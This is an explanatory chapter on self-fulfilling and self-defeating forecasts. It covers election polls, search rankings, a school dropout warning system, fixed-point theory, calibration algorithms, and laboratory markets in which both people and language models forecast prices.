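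An election forecast that lowers turnout can still be right if it affects both candidates' supporters equally. Suppose candidate A has 5,100 supporters and candidate B has 4,900, and a forecast that A will win keeps 5 per cent of each group at home. A still wins, by 4,845 votes to 4,655. If only A's supporters see the forecast, and 5 per cent of them stay at home, A loses by 4,845 votes to 4,900. In the voting game, players on the leading and trailing teams showed no sign of reacting differently, which resembles the first case.

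Westwood and colleagues suspect that the 2016 US presidential election was closer to the second. The websites that published chances of winning had mostly liberal audiences, and Hillary Clinton, the favourite, lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent and Wisconsin by 0.8 per cent. Their suspicion may be right, but the experiment does not establish it, because a game with a $1 stake leaves out civic duty. It also leaves out campaigns, which can read the same forecasts and work harder to get their supporters to the polls.

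Evidence from real elections also suggests that people vote less when they think the result is settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. They also cite field experiments in which phone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people callers reached, while postcards about closeness had no detectable effect. Nobody could check whether the recipients had read the postcards, so the message may never have reached them.

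Randomising individuals shows how individuals respond, but an election result or a market price is a single outcome shared by everyone in the electorate or market. To measure directly how such an outcome responds, a researcher has to randomise among whole electorates, markets or institutions. The US Department of Education did this with schools in 2014, to test early warning systems that predict which pupils will drop out. About half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 pupils in total, adopted one. After a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the researchers found no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. A similar trial in 41 schools over two years had much the same result.

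### How far a search engine can steer clicks

The order of results on a search page is a prediction of what the user wants, and the user's choice depends partly on that order. *Performative power* measures how much influence of this kind a company has. Calculating it requires a list of alternatives to the company's present conduct. Each alternative is scored by the size of the expected change in each person's outcome, whether up or down, averaged over everyone. The highest score is the company's performative power.

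In the wheat example, the economist's power depends on the list of available forecasts. The outcome is the probability of a slump, 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the forecast. If the economist now forecasts 50 per cent, switching to 0 or 100 per cent would change that probability by 0.3, so the economist's power is 0.3. If the economist could move the forecast by only ten points, the power would be 0.06. Neither figure shows whether the forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating, so a forecaster who wants a self-consistent number also needs the response function.

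*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power for online search without help from the search companies. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results during their ordinary searches. The extension recorded about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Where Google's pages normally carried advertisements or shopping boxes, demoting the top result and adding such items cut its clicks by 66 per cent. The effects on Bing were larger but less certain, because the participants seldom used it.

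Suppose the top result normally gets 50 clicks per 100 searches. A 42 per cent cut leaves it with 29, a change of 0.21 clicks per search. This is a lower bound on performative power, because Google could rearrange its pages in ways the experiment did not try, and because a difference between averages does not show changes that cancel out. If a new arrangement makes ten people click a result and stops ten others from clicking it, the average stays the same although 20 people have behaved differently.

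The researchers modelled the experiment on a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and displaying its own prominently, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The experiment is good evidence that such changes divert traffic in the short run, but weaker evidence about a permanent change, because the arrangement varied at random from one search to the next. Users who kept finding worse results at the top might learn to look further down.

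### Comparing pupils on either side of a threshold

The school trials were too short to follow pupils to graduation. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, produced enough data to do so, although nobody had randomised it. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, including test results, family income and race, to estimate the pupil's probability of graduating on time. It then added a margin of error, about 0.03 for nearly everyone, and labelled the pupil high-risk if the sum was below 0.785. A pupil with an estimate of 0.754 was labelled high-risk, while one with 0.756 was labelled moderate-risk.

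Pupils just below and just above the threshold are almost identical, but the state advised schools to attend to one group before the other. Perdomo and colleagues fitted one line to the graduation rates of pupils just below the threshold and another to those just above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. Econometricians call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the same score.

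Among 1,888 pupils near the threshold, being labelled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. An effect of that size would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95 per cent interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with no effect or slight harm. The estimated effect of being labelled moderate-risk rather than low-risk was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

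A dropout warning is supposed to be self-defeating, and several things could explain why this one was not more clearly so. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that schools received no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Schools may have believed the warnings but had little to offer the pupils. Some did not look at the scores at all, since only about two thirds of districts used the system regularly. But Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out a zero effect even in schools that did use it.

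The label may also have done some harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), one former pupil objected that listing children as high-risk amounts to "not even giving them a chance". If counsellors helped some pupils while the label discouraged others, the threshold comparison would measure only the net effect. That comparison also applies only to pupils near the threshold, and a pupil with an estimated probability of 0.3 might respond quite differently.

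The system's forecast errors would have suggested a much larger effect. White pupils with an estimated graduation probability of about 0.35 actually graduated about 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 45 points. Most of that error is much more likely to have come from a badly calibrated model than from the warnings. The interval for the effect at the threshold goes no higher than 11.6 points. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had estimates of about 0.6, so if the warnings explained the whole gap, they would have helped those pupils by only 20 points.

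### Inferring the response from past predictions

Many organisations have only a database of their predictions and the outcomes, with no experiment or threshold to use. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when such data are enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes.

Records of past predictions and outcomes are usually not enough to show whether the target responds to the forecast. Suppose a lender predicts default from one fact, x, the share of a borrower's income that goes to existing debt. It always predicts a default probability of 0.5x, and it charges higher interest to borrowers with higher predictions. Suppose also that the true probability of default is 0.25x + 0.5 × prediction, where the second term is the effect of the extra interest. Since the prediction is 0.5x, the true probability is also 0.5x, exactly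 as the lender predicted. The records would look the same if debt alone made the probability 0.5x and interest had no effect.

The two explanations imply different default rates once the lender changes its model. A borrower with x = 0.4 used to get a prediction of 20 per cent, and 20 per cent of such borrowers defaulted. Suppose a new model predicts 10 per cent for the same borrower and the interest rate falls to match. On the first explanation the chance of default drops to 15 per cent, and on the second it stays at 20. More of the old records would not help the lender tell which explanation is right, because every borrower with x = 0.4 received the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover the effect of a prediction from data in which it is a fixed function of features that may also drive the outcome.

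Random variation in the predictions solves this problem. If borrowers with x = 0.4 had received predictions of 15, 20 and 25 per cent at random, the lender could compare their default rates. Some organisations already add random noise to their predictions to protect privacy. But estimates made this way are reliable only within the range that the noise covered, and a lender can hardly set interest rates at random.

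Accidents sometimes provide similar variation. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the House of Representatives, because its program drew biased conclusions from partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50 per cent, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Since the forecast was mistaken, the actual state of the race cannot easily explain these movements. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them in the same way, and the evidence comes from a single evening.

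Without any randomness, the shape of the forecasting formula may be enough to reveal the response. Suppose that, apart from the effect of interest, the default rate depends linearly on debt, while the lender's formula includes debt squared. Any curve in the default rate must then come from the predictions, and its size indicates how strongly borrowers respond. This works only if the lender is right that the dependence is linear, because otherwise the lender will mistake the curved effect of debt itself for a response.

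Predictions that put people into categories also help measure the response, because the outcome may jump where the category changes, as in Wisconsin. To extend the result to borrowers far from the boundary, the lender has to assume that the category's effect does not depend on their other features.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these methods on census income records, to which they added simulated responses. When one of the helpful conditions held, a model given the old predictions as an input was good at forecasting the effect of new ones. When none held, including the old predictions made its forecasts worse. Because the researchers chose the responses themselves, the test cannot show how often real data meet the conditions. They recommend recording every prediction alongside its outcome and changing a model in small steps, because estimates depend more on assumptions the further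 new predictions are from those people have received.

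## Calculating a forecast that stays true once published

To find a forecast that stays true once published, a forecaster has to solve f(p) = p, where f(p) is the outcome when the published forecast is p. The 1954 argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon guarantees a solution only if f is continuous. Critics have replied that real reactions are often discontinuous, inventive, or meant to prove the forecaster wrong. Perdomo's 2025 theorem allows for discontinuous reactions, but it guarantees only that forecasts are right on average.

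### The 1954 argument

Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in the market for an ordinary commodity and distinguished private forecasts, which nobody in the market hears, from public ones. Suppose wheat growers who expect a price of P dollars a tonne harvest 0.5P thousand tonnes, and the market price per tonne is $300 minus $1 for every thousand tonnes harvested. Without a public forecast, growers expect last year's price of $240, so they harvest 120,000 tonnes and the price is $180. An economist who understands the market can predict this correctly in private. If the economist publishes the prediction and everyone believes it, growers harvest only 90,000 tonnes and the price is $210.

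To find a correct public forecast, the economist writes the price as a function of the forecast, R(P) = 300 − 0.5P, and solves R(P) = P, which gives $200. If growers believe this forecast, they harvest 100,000 tonnes, and the price is $200.

The general argument works for any response function that is continuous, with no jumps, and whose outcome is bounded, as this price is between 0 and 300. The curve must then meet the diagonal, as in the earlier graph of probabilities, and the forecast is right where they meet. Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from a solid ball or cube into itself maps at least one point to itself. A forecaster needs the full theorem only when publishing several numbers at once, such as the prices of wheat and barley.

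Without bounds, the argument fails even if the response is smooth. If sellers always asked $5 more than the published price and there were no price ceiling, every forecast would be $5 too low.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the two conditions are "sufficient, though not necessary" (quoted in Rochberg, 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*), so a market that does not meet one of them may still have a correct public forecast. They also assumed that correct private prediction is possible, so their theorem removes one objection to forecasting in public but does not help an economist who cannot predict the price privately.

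Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole model of the market, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the wheat market, if growers expect a price halfway between last year's $240 and the published figure, the correct public forecast is $192. An economist who assumed full belief would publish $200, and the price would be $190. This $10 error is still smaller than the $15 error from publishing the private forecast of $180.

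Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that this knowledge is sometimes unnecessary. In the model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after being wrong. With enough hermits, behaviour settles at a stable equilibrium, and a forecaster who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. For example, an economist may have no idea whether Merton's depositors will run, but announcing a run would cause one if every depositor believed the announcement.

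### A published election forecast

Simon applied the same reasoning to elections. Some voters may move towards the party that leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect), and others towards the party that trails (the underdog effect). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

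Following the polls can also be reasonable. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models voters who cannot judge how able the candidates are but know that others can. A good poll result is evidence of ability, so some of these voters switch to the leader. But they cannot tell whether the candidate is ahead because of ability or because the public has moved towards that candidate's politics, so they partly mistake a shift in opinion for a sign of ability. The published poll therefore widens the winning margin.

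Suppose a candidate would get 54 per cent of the vote with no forecast, and gains 0.2 points for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. If the forecast is P, the vote is

V = 54 + 0.2(P − 50)

If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 54, the vote will be 54.8. Setting the vote V equal to the published forecast P gives 0.8P = 44, so the self-consistent forecast is 55. If voters favour the underdog by the same amount, the 0.2 becomes −0.2 and the equation becomes 1.2P = 64, so the forecast is 53.3. In both cases the forecast predicts the right winner, and publishing the uncorrected 54 would have been off by only 0.8 points.

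These response rates are invented, and real ones may be lower. A review that Rochberg summarised found no evidence that polls and early broadcasts of returns had a large net effect on election results, but some evidence of several small effects. If the pollster assumes a rate of 0.2 and the true rate is 0.1, the forecast of 55 leads to a vote of 54.5. That half-point error is well within a poll's usual sampling error, so the pollster does not need a very precise estimate of the response.

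Another way to reach 55 is to correct the forecast repeatedly. Publishing 54 would give 54.8, publishing 54.8 would give 54.96, and further corrections would bring the forecast ever closer to 55. Rochberg suggested adding up such chains of reactions as a power series. Here the candidate's lead over 50 is 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + ... = 5.

Buck thought that the 1954 theorem depended on these corrections converging. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake. With a stronger underdog effect, for example, each forecast point above 50 might lower the candidate's vote by 1.5 points, and each point below 50 raise it by 1.5. A forecast of 54 then leads to a vote of 48, a forecast of 48 to a vote of 57, and a forecast of 57 to a vote of 43.5. The corrections get larger each time, yet a forecast of 51.6 is right, because 54 − 1.5 × 1.6 = 51.6. A pollster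 can find it by solving the equation, without publishing the wrong forecasts.

### Whole votes, rounded polls and price tags

Harel accepts the 1954 proof but doubts its assumptions, and distinguishes three kinds of reaction. A reaction is weak if the forecaster can predict it and nobody is trying to falsify the forecast. It is strong if the forecaster cannot predict it, though again nobody is trying to falsify the forecast. It is vicious if people set out to make the forecast false. (These labels have nothing to do with weak and strong anticipation.)

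Even weak reactions may be discontinuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 50 or 60 per cent of the vote but not 55. The cosmologist John Barrow corrected Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that it "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Barrow is right about the theorem, but a self-consistent forecast can exist without it. Suppose the town has a bandwagon effect, so a higher forecast never reduces the candidate's vote. We can try forecasts of 0 votes, 1 vote, 2 votes and so on, stopping at the first one that the actual vote would not exceed. If that is 0, the forecast is right. Otherwise, the previous forecast was at least one vote too low, and raising it by one did not reduce the vote, so the vote is at least the new forecast. Since the vote also does not exceed the new forecast, the two are equal.

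An underdog effect can make every whole-number forecast wrong. Suppose a candidate gets six votes after any forecast of five or fewer, and five votes after any forecast of six or more. No forecast is correct, though forecasts of five and six each miss by only one vote. An error of one vote hardly matters among ten million voters, but the error may be much larger if a small change in the forecast sways many of them at once. The problem also disappears if the system forecasts a probability or an expected vote share, because these can vary continuously even though each person casts a whole vote.

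Rounding raises a similar problem. Harel points out that voters treat a forecast of 42.8752 per cent as 43, so they react only when the rounded number changes. In the underdog example above, a pollster who rounds 53.3 and publishes 53 will see a vote of 53.4, which also rounds to 53. But if the candidate had started at 54.2 instead of 54, publishing 53 would give 53.6 and publishing 54 would give 53.4. Neither forecast would match the rounded result, though each would be off by only 0.6 points.

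Harel's example from economics is the price tag of $39.99. Shops use such prices because they believe that sales drop sharply at $40, which would make demand discontinuous. A jump in demand at $40 does not necessarily mean that the price will jump when the forecast reaches $40. Suppose that it does, and that a forecast of $40 or more discourages shoppers. If the price of a jacket would be $45 after any forecast below $40 and $41 after any forecast of $40 or more, a forecast of $41 would be correct. If the two prices were $42 and $38, no forecast would be correct.

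A response curve can avoid the diagonal only by jumping down across it, so upward jumps and jumps elsewhere do no harm. The 1954 proof doesn't apply to any discontinuous curve, but a self-consistent forecast still exists unless the curve jumps down across the diagonal. Harel concedes that whether such a forecast exists has to be settled case by case.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty and found a more serious problem. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) later claimed only that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions.

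### Inventive and contrary reactions

Harel uses an asteroid to illustrate a strong reaction. A physicist correctly calculates that it will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that stops it. Nobody could have predicted the invention, so Harel argues that the physicist had no response function to work with and that no correct public forecast was possible.

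This objection is mainly about what the forecaster can know. Even if nobody can predict the invention, there may be a definite chance that someone will succeed. Suppose that publishing a probability p of impact prompts enough work to give engineers a 0.4p chance of stopping the asteroid. The probability of impact is then 1 − 0.4p, and a forecast of 71 per cent is self-consistent. The physicist could calculate this without being able to work out the design of the device. The 0.4 would be harder to justify, since for a first asteroid it would be largely guesswork. Harel also acknowledges that creative acts can upset private forecasts, though a public warning may make such acts more likely.

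A vicious reaction removes the self-consistent forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin first. In Harel's version, a scientist publishes a number, and an opponent who controls the outcome and wants the scientist to be wrong then chooses a different number, so every forecast is wrong. The opponent needs enough control over the outcome to do this, which one contrary voter in a large electorate doesn't have.

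Grunberg and Modigliani thought such behaviour was of little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and imagines wheat growers whose price is set by a government economist. They deliberately grow less than the economist predicted, accept lower profits for a season, and use the shortage as evidence that the official price is too low. Harel suggests this may help explain why shortages often follow price controls, but recognises that there is little evidence for it, because firms would hide such a plan and economists have other explanations for the shortages. Growers would also have to trust one another, since each loses income by taking part and would benefit from the higher price anyway.

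### Being right on average

Perdomo sets a less demanding standard than being right on every occasion. Suppose the probability of an event after a forecast of p is

- p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5
- p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

No single forecast is self-consistent, because the event is always slightly more or less likely than the forecast. But a forecaster who faces the situation many times can publish 0.5 on a random half of the occasions and 0.501 on the rest. The event then happens with probability 0.51 after the lower forecast and 0.491 after the higher one. The average forecast and the average probability of the event are both 0.5005.

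An evaluator might give some forecasts more weight than others. If the weight changes continuously with the forecast, 0.5 and 0.501 get almost the same weight and their errors nearly cancel. The forecaster can make the remaining error arbitrarily small by moving the two forecasts closer together. But an evaluator who looks only at forecasts of exactly 0.5 will find that they are too low. Perdomo's introduction refers to passing all bounded tests, but the theorem covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast.

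A bigger jump makes the weakness of this standard more obvious. Suppose the chance of a slump in the wheat price is 80 per cent after any forecast up to 50 per cent. After a higher forecast, banks stop lending to growers, who plant less, and the chance drops to 20 per cent. An economist can be right on average by publishing 50 and 50.1 per cent about equally often, but every forecast is wrong by about 30 percentage points. A grower who noticed the pattern could estimate the chance of a slump much more accurately than the published forecast does.

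The same method works against growers who want to embarrass the economist. Suppose they cause a slump after every forecast up to 50 per cent and prevent one after every higher forecast. If the economist chooses at random between 50 and 50.1 per cent each time, the average forecast will still be about right. This is consistent with Harel's argument, which is about whether any single forecast can come true.

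### Learning to forecast without knowing the response

In these examples the forecaster knows where the jump is. Perdomo's theorem shows how to find calibrated forecasts without knowing the response function, using algorithms for online calibration. These algorithms forecast one case at a time and adjust after each outcome. They are designed for the worst case, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Against any such opponent, good algorithms keep the total error over n rounds to about the square root of n. The same limit holds when people react to a forecast, even out of spite, because they can do no more damage than this opponent.

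Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published one such algorithm, K29, in 2005. Before each forecast, it takes every possible value of p and adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases like the present one and to past forecasts close to p. A positive total indicates that forecasts like p have been too low, and a negative total indicates that they have been too high. The algorithm publishes a value of p where the total is zero. If there is no such value, it publishes 1 when the totals are all positive and 0 when they are all negative.

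K29 can always find a suitable value because its weights vary continuously with p. This is the crossing argument of 1954, except that the continuous function is the forecaster's own record of errors, so people's reactions to the forecast don't have to be continuous.

In each round, the algorithm produces a new rule for turning the facts of a case into a probability. After n rounds, Perdomo's forecaster stops learning and keeps all n rules. For each new case, it picks one rule at random, with equal probability, and publishes that rule's forecast. Its expected error is therefore close to the average error over the n rounds.

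The forecaster can be required to pass several tests at once, such as being right on average among city pupils, among rural pupils and among pupils with high forecasts. Researchers call this multicalibration. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds cut it in half. For ten tests and 95 per cent confidence, Perdomo's formula gives a limit of about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case limits, so actual errors may be much smaller. The guarantee suits a lender or a school system that makes predictions about many thousands of people, but it is of little use for an annual wheat forecast or a presidential election, which provide too few rounds.

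The method answers Palacio-Vera's objection because the forecaster doesn't need to know how much people believe the forecast. It does assume that outcomes are bounded, that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and that forecasts may change outcomes but not the facts on which later forecasts rely. It also assumes that people respond to a given forecast in the same way throughout. If growers stop trusting the economist after a bad year, rules from earlier years may no longer be calibrated. An online algorithm that keeps learning doesn't need this last assumption, since its guarantee holds even against an opponent who changes tactics every round.

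### What calibration can cost

In Perdomo's example with the 0.01 shifts, the calibrated forecaster always publishes a number close to 0.5, and the event happens about half the time, so the expected squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who always publishes 0 has an expected squared error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1 per cent of the time. Always publishing 1 gives the same error, because the event then happens 99 per cent of the time.

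The forecasts themselves keep the event's probability near one half, but the calibrated forecaster's record would not reveal this. An evaluator who saw forecasts of about 50 per cent and an event that happened half the time would probably conclude that the event was a matter of chance and that nobody could have predicted it better. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasters of this kind are performatively stable, meaning that no rival rule would do better on the data their forecasts produced, but a rival rule could produce data that are easier to predict.

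The example is extreme because the event's probability follows the forecast almost exactly. Any forecast from 0 to 1 would be within one percentage point of the probability it produces. A forecaster who accepted an error of that size could choose any of them, but removing the error entirely requires the forecast at which the event is hardest to predict. Squared error favours 0 and 1 equally, even if the event is the failure of a bank.

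## Which self-consistent forecast comes about

A bank like Merton's can have more than one self-consistent forecast, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for one that has three. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run, and readers take it into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

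f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper can publish 10, 60 or 90 per cent and be exactly right. The 1954 existence proofs guarantee at least one such forecast but don't help choose among the three.

### Forecasts that attract and forecasts that repel

Suppose the newspaper doesn't know the formula. It covers many banks of this kind, and each year its forecast is the share of them that had a run the year before. If it starts with 55 per cent, 53.8 per cent of the banks have a run, so it publishes 53.8 the next year and 52.3 the year after. After ten revisions the forecast is 22 per cent, and after 15 it is 10 per cent. If the newspaper starts with 65 per cent instead, the forecast rises to 83 per cent after ten revisions and 89 per cent after 15.

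Neither newspaper would easily notice what was happening. A forecast of 55 per cent is wrong by only 1.2 points, and the newspaper would need records of about 7,000 banks to tell an error of that size from chance. The largest error on the way down to 10 per cent is 5.4 points, at a forecast of 30 per cent.

The slope of f at a self-consistent forecast determines whether revisions move towards it or away from it. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so a forecast one point too high leads to an outcome only 0.4 points too high, and the next forecast is closer. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, which also shrinks errors, though more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so a forecast of 61 per cent produces a run in about 61.2 per cent of banks, and the next forecast is still further from 60 per cent.

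In general, small errors shrink when the response has a slope between −1 and 1, and grow when the slope is above 1. When the slope is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, as in the earlier election with a strong underdog effect, where a forecast of 54 led to a vote of 48.

Smaller corrections cure overshooting. If the pollster in that election moves only halfway from 54 to 48 and publishes 51, the vote is 52.5. Halfway again is 51.75, already close to the self-consistent 51.6. But smaller corrections cannot rescue a forecast of 60 per cent for the bank, because even a small step from 61 towards 61.2 goes the wrong way. For people who learn gradually, the condition for stability is therefore just a slope below 1, as Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019) note in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*

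The slope also helps a forecaster judge whether several self-consistent forecasts could exist. If the slope always stays safely between −1 and 1, there is only one. A continuous response curve can cross the diagonal more than once only if it climbs faster than the diagonal somewhere, meaning that an extra point in the forecast adds more than a point to the outcome. The bandwagon effect in the earlier polling example added only 0.2 points per point, far too little to produce several crossings. Bank runs are more likely to produce them because each withdrawal leaves less money for everyone else.

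### Two markets with the same equilibrium price

In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose the response function, which nobody sees outside one. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares markets in which higher forecasts raise the price with markets in which they lower it. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) gives the details. The researchers divided 78 people, mostly students, into 13 groups of six. In each of 50 periods, every participant forecast the next price and earned up to half a euro, depending on the forecast's accuracy. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the price equation or anyone else's forecasts.

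A computer averaged each group's six forecasts, A, and set the price at

- (20/21)(123 − A) in six markets, which had negative feedback
- (20/21)(A + 3) in seven markets, which had positive feedback

plus a small random amount. The negative markets resemble the wheat market, and the positive ones resemble share trading, where investors who expect a high price buy more and push it up. In both, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 apart from the random amount, and no other shared forecast is self-consistent.

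In the negative markets, the price settled near 60, in most groups well before the tenth period. In the positive markets, people usually agreed with one another after a single period, but the price then swung slowly around 60, and in some groups hovered above it.

The slope rule alone would not have predicted this difference, because the slopes, −20/21 and 20/21, are equal in size. If everyone forecast the last price, forecasts would approach the equilibrium equally slowly in both kinds of market, with the gap taking about 14 periods to halve. The markets differed in how much people learned from being wrong. If everyone in a negative market forecasts 80, the price is 41, and a group that then moves its forecast halfway to that price lands almost exactly on the equilibrium of 60. If everyone in a positive market forecasts 80, the price is 79, so each forecast misses the price by only one even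 though it is 20 away from the equilibrium.

Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. So when the response has a slope close to 1, a record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that a price is near its equilibrium value. People in the positive markets also followed trends. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that these participants on average extrapolated about two thirds of the latest price change, while those in the negative markets extrapolated none. Trend-following helps to explain why prices in the positive markets overshot 60 instead of approaching it gradually.

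### Bubbles among people and language models

Hommes and colleagues had found much larger swings in a 2008 experiment, in which today's price depended on forecasts of tomorrow's. The price was (A + 3)/1.05, where A was the average forecast of the next period's price. This is the earlier asset-price equation with a payment of 3 instead of 5, so the price justified by the payments is 60. On the self-consistent rising paths, the excess over 60 again grows by 5 per cent a period.

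Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, define a bubble in this market as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five of the six human groups produced one, and the average peak across all six was about 790. Four of the five bubbles grew significantly faster than 5 per cent a period. So although the equation allows a bubble in which everyone's forecasts are correct, most of these bubbles were of another kind, in which people extrapolated price rises and their forecasts were repeatedly wrong.

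Researchers have since rerun both experiments with language models in place of people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into the markets of Heemeijer and colleagues. With negative feedback, GPT-4 reached 60 in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 drifted in long swings. Like people, both models followed trends only where feedback was positive, but their strategies varied less than people's. GPT-4 did not converge in either market when it could see only its most recent answer and reasoning.

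Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the 2008 market, using six copies of one model at a time. Three models stayed at or very near 60, five produced bubbles, and seven did neither. Qwen3-14B, one of the five, stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model needs some skill to extrapolate a rising trend, while more capable models work out the value of 60 and forecast that.

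The researchers then built a market from six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs. Every run had the same participants, instructions and price equation, and differed only in the random numbers the models used to generate text. Some markets stayed calm for 25 periods before becoming volatile. A forecaster who knew everything about this market except those random numbers could have done little better than give a bubble a probability of one half. But this was only one mixture, and markets of five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model always produced bubbles.

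Even a model that can work out the justified price has reason to forecast a different one when the other participants' forecasts are far from it. If five participants forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts the justified price of 60, the price is 409, and the sixth forecast is by far the least accurate. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60 in markets with five Qwen3-14B agents, and both switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points a period, out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen3-14B agents averaged 388. The bubbles also rose and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen3-14B agents.

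Some of these models had probably read about the experiment in training. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which nobody had given it. The results are therefore better evidence of how mixtures of forecasters can behave than of how people would. The type of market also matters. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues had models submit buy and sell orders as well as forecasts, and found the models less prone to bubbles than people.

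### Random announcements that come true

When several outcomes are self-consistent, people may look for any shared hint about which to expect. Economists call a hint unrelated to costs, tastes or technology a sunspot, after William Jevons's nineteenth-century theory linking the business cycle to spots on the sun. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, gave the first direct evidence that such hints can affect a market. They designed a market with a high and a low equilibrium price, and announced at random either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". Participants had seen each announcement paired with the matching price during a training phase.

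The announcements determined the price in every session in which traders submitted sealed orders and the market cleared all at once, but in only four of nine sessions in which traders could watch one another's bids and offers. Traders who can see what others are doing need announcements less. The wording also mattered. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012) report in *The Power of Sunspots* that announcements of "sunshine" and "rain", which the training had not linked to prices, had no effect.

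Fehr and colleagues ran a game without training the players first. Two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were, regardless of which numbers they chose. Without a signal, most pairs settled near 50. When both players saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, they learned to choose that number almost every time. Private signals also affected choices when the two players' signals were similar enough, although theory predicts that they should have no effect. An adviser who sends much the same forecast separately to each client may therefore coordinate the clients without publishing anything.

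The experiment by Arifovic and colleagues is closest to an economic forecast. Participants played firms that were more productive when other firms employed more people. There were three self-consistent levels of employment per firm: 6.25, 12.54 and 16. The lowest and highest are stable because the response is flat near them, while 12.54 is unstable because the slope there is about 7. Each period, participants saw an announcement that either low or high employment was forecast, and then each forecast the average employment of the other firms. They had read in the instructions that the announcements were random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen.

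Most groups followed the announcements anyway. In four of the six sessions in which participants earned their firm's profit, employment largely rose and fell with the announced forecast. Of the other two, one drifted towards high employment and the other towards low. When pay depended on forecasting accuracy, five of six sessions followed the announcements, and did so more closely, while the sixth ended at low employment. Because most groups followed them, the randomly generated announcements would have looked like accurate forecasts to anyone who compared them with later employment.

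Following the announcements also meant earning less. A firm earned 8 a period at high employment and 3.125 at low employment. In the long run, the announcements would be "high" about 60 per cent of the time, so a group that always followed them would average about 6.05, about a quarter less than it could have earned by ignoring every "low" forecast.

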